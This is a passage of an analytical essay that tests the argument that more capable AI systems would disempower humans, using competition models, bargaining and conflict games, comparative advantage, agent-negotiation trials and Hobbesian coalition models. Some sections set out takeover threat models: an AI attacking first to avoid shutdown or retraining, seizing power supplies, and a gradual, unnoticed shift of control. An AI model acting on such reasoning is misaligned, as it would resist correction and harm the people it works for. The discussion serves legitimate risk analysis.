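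### Inferior species that survive

The ecological principle of competitive exclusion is a stricter version of the expectation that weaker competitors lose. Under this principle, if two species live on the same single limiting resource in the same uniform place, one eventually drives out the other. In simple models, the number of species that can live together indefinitely cannot exceed the number of limiting resources. Yet a meadow contains dozens of plant species that need much the same light, water and nutrients.

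*Competition and biodiversity in spatially structured habitats* (Tilman, 1994) offers an explanation that still ranks species by competitive strength. The habitat consists of many sites, each with room for one plant. As in the jungle model, a superior species always displaces an inferior one and is never displaced by one, but it must first reach the site. Plants also die and leave their sites empty.

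Call the death rate D, and let each species spread at a rate c. The superior species gains sites at the rate c₁p₁(1 − p₁), where p₁ is the fraction it holds, because its seeds take any site it doesn't already have. It loses sites at the rate Dp₁. Setting the two equal gives

p₁ = 1 − D/c₁

With a death rate of 0.1 and a spreading rate of 0.2, the superior species holds half the sites. It can't hold more because, at that level, its plants die as fast as their seeds reach new sites.

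An inferior species can settle only on empty sites, and it loses plants both to death and to the superior species. If it spreads at a rate of 0.8, its gains match its losses when

0.8 × (0.5 − p₂) = 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5

which gives p₂ = 0.25. It holds a quarter of the sites permanently, and the remaining quarter are empty. To survive at all, it has to spread at a rate above c₁²/D, which is 0.4 here, twice the rate of the species above it.

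More species can persist below these two in the competitive hierarchy if each spreads fast enough. Adler and Mosquera (2000) credit Tilman with extending earlier work to show that any number of species can coexist this way. Gross (2008) describes the hierarchy in such models as strict and the same everywhere, so the inferior species don't need a place where the ranking reverses.

A species that wins every encounter can still be more vulnerable to habitat loss than the species it beats. If half the sites in the example become uninhabitable, the superior species dies out because it spreads too slowly to replace its dead in the sites that remain. The inferior species' share of the original sites then rises from 25 percent to 37.5 percent.

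Whether any of this carries over to agents that plan depends mostly on whether they also have to trade competitive strength against speed of spreading. Plants do, because a parent can make a few large seeds, which compete well, or many small ones, which travel. AI systems may not. If they can copy themselves as quickly as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the stronger competitor would also spread faster. In the model, the weaker competitor then dies out. If the stronger species spread at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the weaker one would have to spread at more than 1.6 to survive.

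A planning agent could also close the gaps deliberately. It might guard vacant sites or reduce its own death rate, and as the death rate approaches zero, the superior species fills every site. But planning doesn't put an agent everywhere at once. A large firm may be able to beat any small rival in any market it enters, but small firms may do well for years in markets it hasn't yet entered. AI systems that needed data centres, power stations or factories would face similar delays, at least for a while.

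Even where the model applies and the inferior species survives, each of its plants loses its site when a superior seed lands there. In the example, an inferior plant lasts five units of time on average, compared with ten for a superior one. The survival of its kind would do little to satisfy an agent that wanted to stay in one place.

### When fighting isn't worth it

A stronger side that expects to win may still decide not to fight. A farmer who loses lettuces to rabbits could dig out every warren nearby, but it is cheaper to put up a fence or accept a few losses. The rabbits keep living in the wood because they are hard to catch, not because the farmer likes or needs them. The example therefore counts against premise 3, not premise 5.

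Greater capability doesn't necessarily end such tolerance, because it makes rabbits easier to fence out as well as easier to get rid of. A lead in capability doesn't settle which of the two becomes easier faster. What the farmer wants does matter. If he wants the lettuces, a fence is enough. If he wants to plough up the wood, a fence won't help the rabbits, and he will avoid the wood only until he runs out of easier land.

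When the two sides can't avoid each other, they may still agree on a division, and the weaker side gets a share because it can reduce what the stronger side would gain by fighting. In the earlier case, one side fights ten times as well and the shares are 76 and 24 out of a pool of 100. If an open battle would destroy a fifth of the pool, fighting would leave them with about 61 and 19 on average. Any division that gave the weaker side between 19 and 39 would therefore leave neither side worse off than a battle would.

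Garfinkel and Skaperdas agree that the destruction caused by war gives both sides a reason to settle, but add that the sides settle "in the shadow of conflict" and must keep their weapons to be taken seriously. Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, model evenly matched sides and find that each always spends more on arms to guard a settlement than it would to fight, and so produces less for consumption.

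Looking further ahead can make both sides prefer fighting to settling. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a victory may change the balance of power permanently, while a settlement has to be defended again the next year. Suppose the winner of a battle could then disarm permanently and use everything the two sides own, which would yield 200 a year. Settling on the shares above gives the stronger side 76 + 76 = 152 over two years. Fighting in the first year gives it about 61 on average that year and a 76 percent chance of 200 the next, for an average total of about 213. The weaker side also does better on average by fighting, with 67 instead of 48.

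This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the losses from conflict to restrain AI systems, because some of these systems might care about the very distant future and expect to be around for it. However, the calculation assumes that both sides judge a gamble only by its average result. An agent that faced a 24 percent chance of permanently losing everything in a fight might prefer the smaller certain income, particularly if it expected its advantage to grow and could fight later on better terms. A settlement with such an agent might hold for years and then fail without warning.

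AI Impacts mentions another possibility, that minds only slightly beyond our own may have access to highly destructive ideas. If so, an AI system wouldn't need a large general lead to destroy humanity. But an idea that makes things easy to destroy doesn't necessarily make them easy to secure. If the weaker side can also get hold of it, that side can threaten terrible losses without any hope of winning. The first side to acquire such a weapon would have a reason to use it before the other caught up, so timing matters more in this case than which side is stronger.

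### Intelligence against other resources

Humans are less capable than the AI systems in these predictions, but they start with nearly all the money, land, weapons and legal authority. AI Impacts questions why intelligence should outweigh all of that. The contest model gives some idea of how large the advantage in capability would have to be.

Suppose AI systems start with 1 percent of all resources, humans have the other 99 percent, and m is 1. Both sides choose their effort as before, and each unit of the AI systems' effort counts for more than a unit of the humans' effort:

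| AI systems' advantage in fighting | Their share of the pool |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 10 times | 30% |
| 33 times | 50% |
| 100 times | 71% |
| 2,400 times | 98% |

A 33-fold advantage makes up for starting with one ninety-ninth of the other side's resources. The paradox of power now works against humans, because they are the rich side with much to lose, while the AI systems are the poor side that puts everything into the fight. These figures aren't a forecast, since nobody knows the value of m or how to measure the advantage. But they show that the more intelligent side can come out ahead even if intelligence isn't worth more than all other resources combined, as long as it makes that side's own resources count for much more.

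The main disagreement is over whether intelligence does that. The best answer to AI Impacts is that agents use intelligence to get the other resources. The second species argument relies on this idea. In a passage reproduced in BlueDot Impact's *Why might misaligned advanced AI cause catastrophe*, Carlsmith attributes human power over chimpanzees to intelligence rather than physical strength. *A response to the Richards et al.'s The Illusion of AI's*, a LessWrong post, reproduces a similar argument that people, though much weaker than rhinos, hunted them almost to extinction because they could build tools, track the animals' movements and design vehicles. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail* argues that fast reactions, perfect memory of all public data, and plans too complicated for people to make in time would be enough to make AI dangerous, without anything more exotic.

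The animal examples do show that a large lead in strength can be of no help. But a rhino only charges a hunter it can see. Rhinos can't notice that they are losing a long contest and shift their resources into winning it. In the contest models, the weaker side keeps a substantial share because it makes that shift. Humans can make it too, if they realise in time that there is a contest. An open attack would make the contest obvious, but a gradual transfer of work and decisions might not, and then F₂ could stay close to zero while humans still owned almost everything.

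An AI system also depends on people in a way that humans never depended on rhinos, because it runs on computers and electricity that people own. For some time, its opponents would therefore control its resources as well as their own, so their initial advantage matters more than the comparison with animals suggests. That advantage lasts only as long as people are able and willing to withhold the computers and electricity, and firms and governments that profit from AI systems have strong reasons to keep supplying them.

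## Exchange between unequal agents

An AI system that needs electricity could seize a power station or buy power from its owners. If strong agents gain more by buying from weak ones than by robbing or ignoring them, weak agents can get some of what they want even from agents who don't care about them. Premise 5 (indifference) would then be false, because the strong would need the weak for something.

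### Comparative advantage

Someone who is better than everyone else at everything may still gain by buying from them. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, an idea they usually credit to David Ricardo. A person has a comparative advantage in making something if she gives up less of other things to make it than others do, even if she isn't the best at making it.

Suppose Maria can make 100 loaves or 100 candles in an hour, while Tom can make 1 loaf or 4 candles. Maria is far better at both, but she gives up one candle for each loaf she makes, while Tom gives up four. Maria therefore has the comparative advantage in bread and Tom has it in candles, and both gain if she trades him bread for candles at any rate between one and four candles per loaf.

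If one loaf trades for two candles, Tom can spend an hour making four candles and swap them for two loaves. He could have baked only one loaf in that hour. Maria bakes the two loaves in 72 seconds and gets four candles that would have taken her 144 seconds to make, so she saves 72 seconds.

| Candles per loaf | Loaves Tom gets for an hour's work | Time Maria saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | None |
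| 2 | 2 | 72 seconds |
| 3 | 1⅓ | 96 seconds |
| 4 | 1 (no gain) | 108 seconds |

The same range of prices works no matter how far ahead Maria is. If she could make 10,000 of either good in an hour, trading at two candles a loaf would still get Tom twice as much bread as he could bake himself, though Maria would now save less than a second.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Maria has to tell Tom what she wants, check his candles and carry them home. If this takes her more than 108 seconds for each hour he works, it outweighs her saving and no price suits them both. If she bakes 10,000 loaves an hour, the limit is just over one second. So Tom's comparative advantage never disappears, but it can become too small to be worth her time unless she also gets faster at dealing with him.

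The theorem also compares trading only with being left alone. As a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Comparative Advantage and AI* points out, it doesn't rule out that a trader could do even better by killing the other and taking his things. Suppose Maria could fit an oven into Tom's workshop and make ten more loaves an hour. Trading with him saves her at most 108 seconds for each hour he works, which is worth three loaves, so she does better by throwing him out if nothing stops her.

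In the same discussion, one participant claims that Europeans didn't trade much with Native Americans, and another calls this "wildly mistaken". The reply is right, since colonists bought furs from Native Americans for generations. But settlers took land from them over the same period, so a history of profitable trade doesn't show that the weaker side was safe.

A stronger trader may also keep trading but cheat. *Asymmetric Power and Market Failure* (Ertürk, 2016) gives the example of an employer who cheats an undocumented migrant worker of her wages, knowing that she can't realistically go to court. In the paper's model, both sides gain by cooperating, but the stronger side can instead shift the costs of the exchange onto the weaker one. It does so whenever the costs it can shift are greater than what it would gain by cooperating.

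Suppose, with invented numbers, that the employer and the worker each get 14 if they cooperate and 10 if they squabble on equal terms. If the employer is strong enough to shift a cost of 6 from himself to the worker, he gets 16 and she gets 4. Together they now have 20 instead of 28, but he prefers this, and she stays as long as she can't get more than 4 elsewhere. Ertürk finds that her ability to leave is what restrains the employer. If she can soon find other work, he loses her labour when he squeezes her.

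Even an honest trade may not pay enough to live on. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour. Trade can't leave Tom worse off than working alone, provided that he can still work alone. If he owns his workshop, Maria has to pay him for it, and he might live comfortably on the rent. If he rents it, Maria outbids him, because she can get ten loaves an hour out of the building while he can't earn more than four. He then loses the place where he could have worked alone, even though nobody has robbed him.

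### Working horses

Working horses had no way to support themselves without employment. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), reports that England had 3.25 million of them in 1901, long after railways had taken over long-distance haulage. By 1924, after the internal combustion engine arrived, there were fewer than 2 million. Clark points out that every horse could have kept its job at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for its feed.

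The replacement of horses by lorries is compatible with comparative advantage. Horses were presumably less inferior to lorries at some jobs than at others, and someone who owned both would have used the horses for those jobs if horses had cost nothing to keep. But if a horse's work brings in £3 a week and it eats £4 worth of hay, its owner loses £1 a week. The land that grew the hay could also grow food for people, so a horse had to earn more than its field was worth to anyone else.

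Horses were in a worse position than most people are. They owned no land or shares in lorry companies, they couldn't learn to drive, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. A person whose labour has lost its value can live on rent, savings or a pension, as long as other people respect her right to them. The horse is a counterexample to the claim that anyone with a comparative advantage can earn a living, but it doesn't show that people would end up like horses. In rich countries today, most horses depend on people who enjoy riding or keeping them. Premise 5 fails for these horses because their owners' goals include them, rather than because their work is needed.

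### Trading with ants

Humans don't trade with ants, and this is a common reply to the suggestion that AI systems might trade with humans. Grace (2023) argues that the reason is not, as people assume, that ants have nothing to offer or that humans could simply take it. Ants could clean the inside of pipes, chase insects off crops or deliver glue to a crack in a wall, and humans can't get most of this work out of them by force.

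Grace also thinks ants would be cheap. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 if it were sugar. She guesses that for $5 a day they could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour. Humans don't hire ants because they can't tell them what work they want done or offer to pay for it. Even an agreement that the ants leave the house and the owner doesn't kill them would benefit both sides.

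AI systems can talk to people, so the communication barrier that keeps people from trading with ants wouldn't apply to them. Grace argues convincingly that even a very weak agent can be useful. But ants can do many things that humans can't, and she grants that AI systems may eventually be able to do everything humans can. People would then be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to people. Humans can't build a machine as small and cheap as an ant, but an AI system might be able to build a robot that does a cleaner's job for less than the cleaner needs to live on.

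Ants also have weaker partners of their own. Grace's examples include leafcutter ants, which grow a fungus for food. The ants feed it leaves, stop collecting any kind that harms it, and have domesticated it so thoroughly that it no longer produces spores. A fungus has no preferences, but an agent with preferences could be useful, safe and well fed in this position and still have no say over what happened to it.

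### A game of attack and trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that giving AI systems certain legal rights would make trade more attractive than conflict. They mainly consider systems of moderate power, which could do humans serious harm but couldn't be sure of winning. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. If a company finds that its system has unwanted goals, it will want to shut it down or retrain it, and a system that expects this has a reason to strike first. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other:

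| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore the AI system, it gets a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. So it attacks whatever it expects humans to do, and humans have the same reason to attack it. Each ends up with 1,000, when each could have had 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the result depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

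Forbidding people to delete AI systems might not be enough. Humans could still make a system work almost entirely for them, and they would prefer this to ignoring it only if they got more than 3,000. The system would obey only if it got more than the 1,000 it could expect from a fight. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999, which is still enough to create the original dilemma. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the protection later, because whatever the AI system gains from it comes out of their share.

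Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because there might be nobody left to sue. But courts could enforce small deals, such as an exchange of computer time for a vaccine. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep making deals until one attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got by attacking.

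This result holds only if agents discount later gains (value them less than earlier ones) very little from one deal to the next. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But if each deal is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, so attacking is better. For trade to be better, the discount has to be below 3/5,000, or 0.06 percent a deal. With one deal a day, that is about 20 percent a year, and a fairly patient agent could have a discount below that. But any risk that trade will end, because the other side attacks or runs out of things to sell, has the same effect as a discount.

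A more serious problem is that the winner of a fight gets 5,000 once, while traders can go on earning forever. A real winner could keep using what it had taken. If the loser's former land and energy brought the winner another 4 every round, trading for 3 a round would never catch up. In the previous section's example of a battle whose winner could disarm permanently, the gains from winning also lasted, and looking further ahead again favoured fighting. Trade can keep the peace among patient agents only if the weaker side's work is worth more to the stronger side than the resources the weaker side uses.

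Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when both sides would do better by trading, because an agent that expects an attack should attack too. If mutual trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice when the chance that the other side will also trade is above one in six. If mutual trade is worth only 5,001, that chance has to be above 99.9 percent. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

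Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the claim that trade makes peace more attractive, but the people in these studies could expect to remain useful to one another. Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends on whether humans and AI systems could expect the same.

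### Whether people would have anything to sell

AI systems might trade with people for their land and other resources, but only until they had bought what they wanted. After that, people would have to sell their work. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It is better than people at repairing its own computers, but if it is short of chips, steering a repair robot takes up computing time that it could use to find primes. People don't need chips to live, so the system may prefer to pay them for the repairs.

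If the system is short of energy instead, people have no comparative advantage, because they need energy too and produce less with it. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Competition for chips may eventually turn into competition for energy. Chip factories need energy, land and materials, and the chips need electricity to run. A system that is short of chips has a reason to build more factories, and the more it builds, the more it competes for things that people also need.

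The economist Noah Smith, whom Salib and Goldstein cite, argued in 2024 that people could keep well-paid jobs because AI would be more valuable doing other work. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies the same reasoning to a radiologist. She can keep the work that calls for judgement because the computing power needed to do it could instead diagnose thousands of other scans. Econlib adds that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the gain.

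Yudkowsky argued against this view in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He observed that comparative advantage didn't keep horses from being sent to glue factories once there were cars, and that Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. In their book, he and Soares add that if an AI system can copy itself almost instantly, as they expect, its workforce will be limited only by the machines and power needed to run the copies.

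More recent writers have also questioned how long comparative advantage can protect workers. *AI Job Loss and the Limits of Comparative Advantage* (Lewis, 2026) presents the LessWrong writer claywren's argument that superhuman AI may end this protection, which has held since the Luddites. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy where computers can do all valuable work. He finds that as computing power grows, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work.

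Suppose the computing needed to do an accountant's work for a year costs $200,000. Restrepo's result implies that the accountant could earn about that much. If the cost of the computing fell to $2,000, her pay would too, and she couldn't live on it. He also finds that wages shrink toward zero as a share of total income, so most of the gains would go to whoever owned the computers.

Smith and Yudkowsky can agree about the theorem of comparative advantage. They differ over which resources AI systems will be short of, and whether anything will stop AI systems from taking them. Under Restrepo's result, how people who live by their work will fare depends on how cheap computing becomes. Comparative advantage could support them for a long time if computing stays expensive, but cheap computing is also what would let AI systems do so much.

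### When AI agents bargain for people

When trade benefits both sides, they still have to agree on a price, and the more capable side may also be better at negotiating it. Researchers have tested this by having stronger and weaker AI agents bargain with one another.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over electronic devices, vehicles and property, using real products and retail prices but no real customers. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer had a budget, and the two agents had up to thirty rounds to reach a deal.

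To measure the cost of having a weaker agent, Zhu and colleagues compared prices in 39 negotiations that ended in a deal with every pairing of models they compared. Their baseline was the average price when DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, bargained with itself. Three weaker models paid about 1 to 2 percent more than the baseline when they bought from DeepSeek-R1, and received about 7, 8 and 14 percent less when they sold to it. These percentages are based on average dollar prices, so the most expensive properties affect them most.

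Some weak agents also made deals that they should have refused. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget about 12 percent of the time as a buyer and sold below cost about 8 percent of the time as a seller. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 1.7 and 0.5 percent. In other cases, buyers revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the retail price. Traders are assured of gaining from comparative advantage only if they turn down bad offers, so someone whose agent accepts such offers could end up worse off than if she hadn't traded.

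Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a trial in which people traded their own belongings through AI agents. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and bargained with the other agents without checking back. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People exchanged goods based only on the results of one all-Opus market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

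For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against an average price of about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each in the mixed markets. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference to what it paid or received, once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

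People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A gap that small could easily be chance, but a larger trial might find that people notice a little. They might also pay more attention if they were selling a house instead of unwanted belongings.

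Haiku's users may well have been better off trading than not, since they rated the deals as fair and had chosen which items to sell, but they got less of the gain. The same could happen to Tom, who benefits from any price below four candles a loaf. If Maria bargains him up to 3.9, an hour of making candles gets him barely more bread than an hour of baking would, and she keeps nearly all the gain. He is still slightly better off than without the trade, which is all that comparative advantage guarantees.

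## Alliances, law and enforcement

A weak agent may gain by trading with a strong one, but comparative advantage doesn't stop the strong one from robbing it. People usually rely on each other or on enforced laws for protection. The argument is based on ranking agents individually, which may be a poor guide to what happens once they can form alliances or live under rules.

### Hobbes on equality

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that differences in strength between people matter very little, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. If he is right, nobody can keep taking things from other people at negligible risk to themselves, so premise 3 (decisiveness) fails even if some people are clearly stronger than others. However, being able to kill someone does not mean being able to get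 what one wants from him.

Hobbes thought that people's minds were even more equal than their bodies, leaving aside skills such as science that few people have. Practical judgement comes from experience, and people who attend to the same things for the same length of time gain about the same amount. This wouldn't be true of AI systems, because a thousand copies of one system that shared what they learned could gain a thousand years of experience in a year. The copies would also be hard to kill, since an attacker would have to find them all.

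Attackers can combine too. Hobbes expected that if someone planted a field or built a good house, others would arrive "with forces united" to take it, and perhaps his life as well. The new owners would then face the same danger. Without a power that everyone fears, people own things only as long as they can hold on to them. Promises don't help much, because people easily break their word if they have nothing to fear from it. Hobbes's solution is for each person to give up the right to take whatever he likes, provided others do the same.

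In Hobbes's view, weak agents get some protection from their ability to hurt the strong, but they need enforcement to get much of what they want. Economists have since modelled several parts of this problem, starting from a ranking in which the strong can rob the weak.

### The danger of being second

Suppose the strongest of three agents owns 10 units of wealth, the second owns 8 and the weakest owns 5. Each can attack one weaker agent at a cost of 1, and they all choose at the same time. An attacker gets everything its victim owned, plus anything its victim has just taken from someone else.

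The strongest agent attacks the second, which has more to take than the weakest. The second agent expects this, so it leaves the weakest alone, because it would spend resources on the attack and then lose whatever it took to the strongest. The strongest ends up with 17, the second with nothing, and the weakest with the 5 it started with.

Piccione and Rubinstein's *The curse of wealth and power* (2004) proves that if there are at least three agents, stronger agents start out richer, and attacks cost little enough, the second-strongest agent can always expect to end up poorer than some weaker agent. With more than three agents, the strongest may choose its victim partly at random. But if, for example, the weakest agent owns 5 and an attack costs 1, the strongest must attack the second strongest at least 80 percent of the time. Otherwise, the second strongest would always do better by robbing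 the weakest than by leaving everyone alone, which the paper proves can't happen in equilibrium.

The weakest agent does nothing to make itself safe. In the argument's terms it is lucky, but reliably so. It is safe because a thief can lose stolen goods to a stronger thief. If thieves could keep what they stole, the second agent would rob the weakest while the strongest robbed the second, and the weakest would end up with nothing.

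The result also depends on each agent attacking only one other. If the strongest could easily rob everyone, the weakest would lose its 5 as well. Piccione and Rubinstein also show that the second strongest agent can escape the curse if everyone starts with equal wealth. A powerful AI system might therefore seize a rival system's data centres before people's houses, but only if the rival owned more of what it wanted.

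### Forming coalitions

The agents in the previous model never join forces. *Coalition formation under power relations* (Piccione and Razin, 2009) lets them form groups and assumes that each agent cares only about its rank in society. Everyone in a stronger group ranks above everyone in a weaker one, and individual strength decides the order within each group.

They give an example with seven agents, numbered from 1, the strongest, to 7, the weakest. The agents are so nearly equal that a larger group always beats a smaller one. The following arrangement is stable:

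| Group | Places in society |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 and 7 | 1st to 4th |
| 2 and 6 | 5th and 6th |
| 4 | 7th |

Agent 7 is the weakest individual but comes fourth, ahead of agent 2. Agent 4 is stronger than three of the others but comes last.

Agents 3, 5 and 7 might want to throw out agent 1, since they would still be the largest group and would each move up a place. But agents 1, 2, 4 and 6 could then form a group of four and push them to the bottom, so they leave agent 1 where it is. Piccione and Razin prove that this arrangement remains stable however much strength each agent adds to a group, as long as the order of individual strength stays the same. But if agent 1 disappears, the corresponding arrangement puts agents 2, 4 and 6 in power and splits up the old ruling group.

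They also find that a stable society can rank its members by individual strength only if the strongest agent is stronger than all the others *combined*. Otherwise, the others can unite against it and each move up a place. Premise 1 (ranking) requires much less, since the strongest agent only has to be able to beat each of the others separately.

But coalitions don't generally protect weak agents. Only one agent can hold each place in society, so agent 7 can rise only if someone else falls. Weak agents are most useful as allies when the stronger ones are closely matched. Suppose one AI system has a strength of 50, another has 49, and all humans together have 2. Any two of the three can beat the third, so humans are as valuable an ally as either system. If the first system has 60 and the second has 39, the first can beat the other two together, so neither system gains from an alliance with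 humans. Even when humans are useful allies, the two systems may join forces against them, or the winning system may turn on them afterwards.

### A ruler who takes a little from everyone

Anderlini, Felli and Piccione (2024), in *The Emergence of Enforcement*, show how Hobbes's common power might arise from theft. They assume that robbers lose something whenever they rob, that each extra unit is harder to take than the one before, and that the easiest agents to rob are those who have stolen a lot themselves. Each agent first decides whether to produce things or arm itself, and those who produce can't rob anyone later.

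In their example, two agents start with 100 each, or 110 each if they cooperate in production. The stronger can take 80 from the weaker by spending 60 on arms. It therefore does so and ends up with 120, leaving the weaker with 20.

A ruler stronger than both would take 40 from each, leaving each with 70 if both produced. If the middle agent robbed the weakest instead, it would become the easier target, and the ruler would take 120 from it alone.

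| Situation | Ruler's net gain | Middle agent ends with | Weakest agent ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ruler, middle agent robs | – | 120 | 20 |
| Ruler, both others produce | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Ruler, middle agent robs | 45 | 0 | 20 |

Anderlini and colleagues print inconsistent figures for the cost of theft, so the table uses costs calculated from their formula. The agents would make the same choices either way.

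The weakest agent has 70 instead of 20, although the ruler doesn't care about it and never promised to protect it. The ruler would gain more if the middle agent turned to robbery, but the middle agent can see what would happen next. The middle agent loses the most from having a ruler, since without one it could have robbed the weakest agent and ended up with 120 instead of 70.

A ruler with more subjects takes less from each. With these costs it wants 80 in total, so it can take 0.8 from each of a hundred subjects if they all produce. Anderlini and colleagues prove that, with enough agents and one ruler above the rest, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone except the ruler produces.

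Theft is less common in this model when every agent can be ranked against every other by strength. At most two agents, including the ruler, then arm themselves. Suppose three did, and each robbed the next one down. With the costs in the example, the middle robber would take 120 from the one below and lose 140 to the one above. It would do better to produce, because the top robber would then skip it and rob the lower one, who had more stolen goods.

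Robbery can spread without the ruler ordering it. Suppose the ruler has many lieutenants, none of whom can rob another, and each has one weaker agent to rob. If they all do so, the ruler again takes 120 in total, but the lieutenants now share the loss. With thirteen or more lieutenants, each loses less than 10 to the ruler and does better by robbing than by producing. The same society also has a peaceful equilibrium, and the model doesn't predict which equilibrium the society will reach.

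The model requires goods that thieves can store. Anderlini and colleagues cite evidence that complex states developed where people grew cereals, which keep well, and were less likely where productive roots and tubers were available. The cost of theft must also be high enough to stop the ruler from taking everything. If the part of that cost that rises with the total taken were ten times lower, the ruler in the example would want to take 800, but its two subjects own only 220 between them. An AI system that was very good at collecting goods might leave its subjects with nothing.

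### Claims that need a justification

Laws usually determine which claims people may make, as well as punishing theft. *Equilibrium in a Civilized Jungle* (Rubinstein and Yıldız, 2021) adds such laws to a jungle in which each agent gets one object, such as a room. Society accepts criteria, such as education or seniority, for deciding who deserves a room. An agent has a justified claim if, by at least one criterion, it is the most deserving of all those who want the room, including the present occupant. If several agents have justified claims, the strongest of them gets the room.

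How much this helps the weak depends on the criteria. If need is the only criterion, and no two agents are equally needy, strength makes no difference, and the agents get the same rooms as if they had chosen in order of need. The strongest still wins if strength is an accepted criterion, or if each agent may claim to deserve a room simply because of who it is, since every claim is then justified.

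Combining reasonable criteria can produce endless disputes. Suppose a society accepts both seniority and need. Of three people, Ann is the most senior, Ben has the greatest need, and Cal comes second on both criteria. Cal is the strongest, followed by Ann and then Ben.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Large room | Quiet room | Small room |
| Ben | Quiet room | Large room | Small room |
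| Cal | Large room | Small room | Quiet room |

Suppose Ann has the large room, Ben has the quiet one and Cal has the small one. Cal can take the large room from Ann, because he needs it more and is stronger. Ann then takes the quiet room from Ben, because she is more senior and stronger. But now Ben also wants the large room, and Cal is neither the most senior nor the neediest of the three. He can no longer justify keeping it, so Ann takes it back. Ben returns to the quiet room, Cal returns to the small one, and the dispute starts again. Rubinstein and Yıldız prove that no arrangement of these rooms is stable.

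In another of their examples, the only stable arrangement is inefficient. Two people would like to swap rooms, but one of them couldn't justify keeping his new room, because two other people want it and each has a better claim to it by one of the criteria.

This model assumes that even the strongest agent won't take a room without a justification. It therefore describes what a law can do for weak agents once strong ones obey it, but doesn't explain why the strong ones would obey. In the model of enforcement, the ruler gives everyone else a reason to obey, but nobody can punish the ruler.

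### Corporations and states

Companies can already do things that no individual could, so if the argument were sound, one might expect them to have left people with very little by now. Katja Grace raises this objection in AI Impacts' list of counterarguments. In a passage that a reader quotes in the forum discussion *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, she observes that companies seek power and pursue goals that aren't aligned with human goals. But in her view, their goals overlap with human goals enough that many people are glad they exist, and people and other organised groups can keep the resulting problems more or less under control.

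*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, another forum post, points out that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. If the argument applies to companies, it should apply even more strongly to these governments.

The objection does show that weaker agents can get what they want even when a more capable agent has somewhat different goals. A supermarket is far more capable than any of its customers, but they can still buy the food they want from it.

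The usual reply is that companies and states consist of people and need people. A company that poisoned everyone would have no workers, customers or shareholders left, and its managers would have poisoned themselves and their families. Someone would probably refuse an order or tell the police first. A company's intelligence also comes from its employees and their tools, so its opponents can hire similar people and buy similar tools. If AI systems did the work and carried out the orders, most of these protections would disappear, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The record of companies is therefore good evidence that premise 5 (indifference) is false of today's powerful organisations, but weak evidence about indifferent agents.

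Companies are also subject to the law, so a firm that robs its customers has to deal with a stronger state, much as the middle agent has to deal with the ruler. States are therefore a better test of the argument, and their record is much worse. Some have protected people's lives and property for centuries, while others have killed or starved millions of their own subjects. The reader who quotes Grace suspects that some people who fear AI would find her description of companies almost as frightening. The comparison would give those people a reason to worry about both.

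### Whether AI systems would keep a law that protects people

Hobbes thought that law needs a power above everyone it governs. Some writers hope that AI systems would obey the law even if no human power could force them to, because they would need it to deal with one another.

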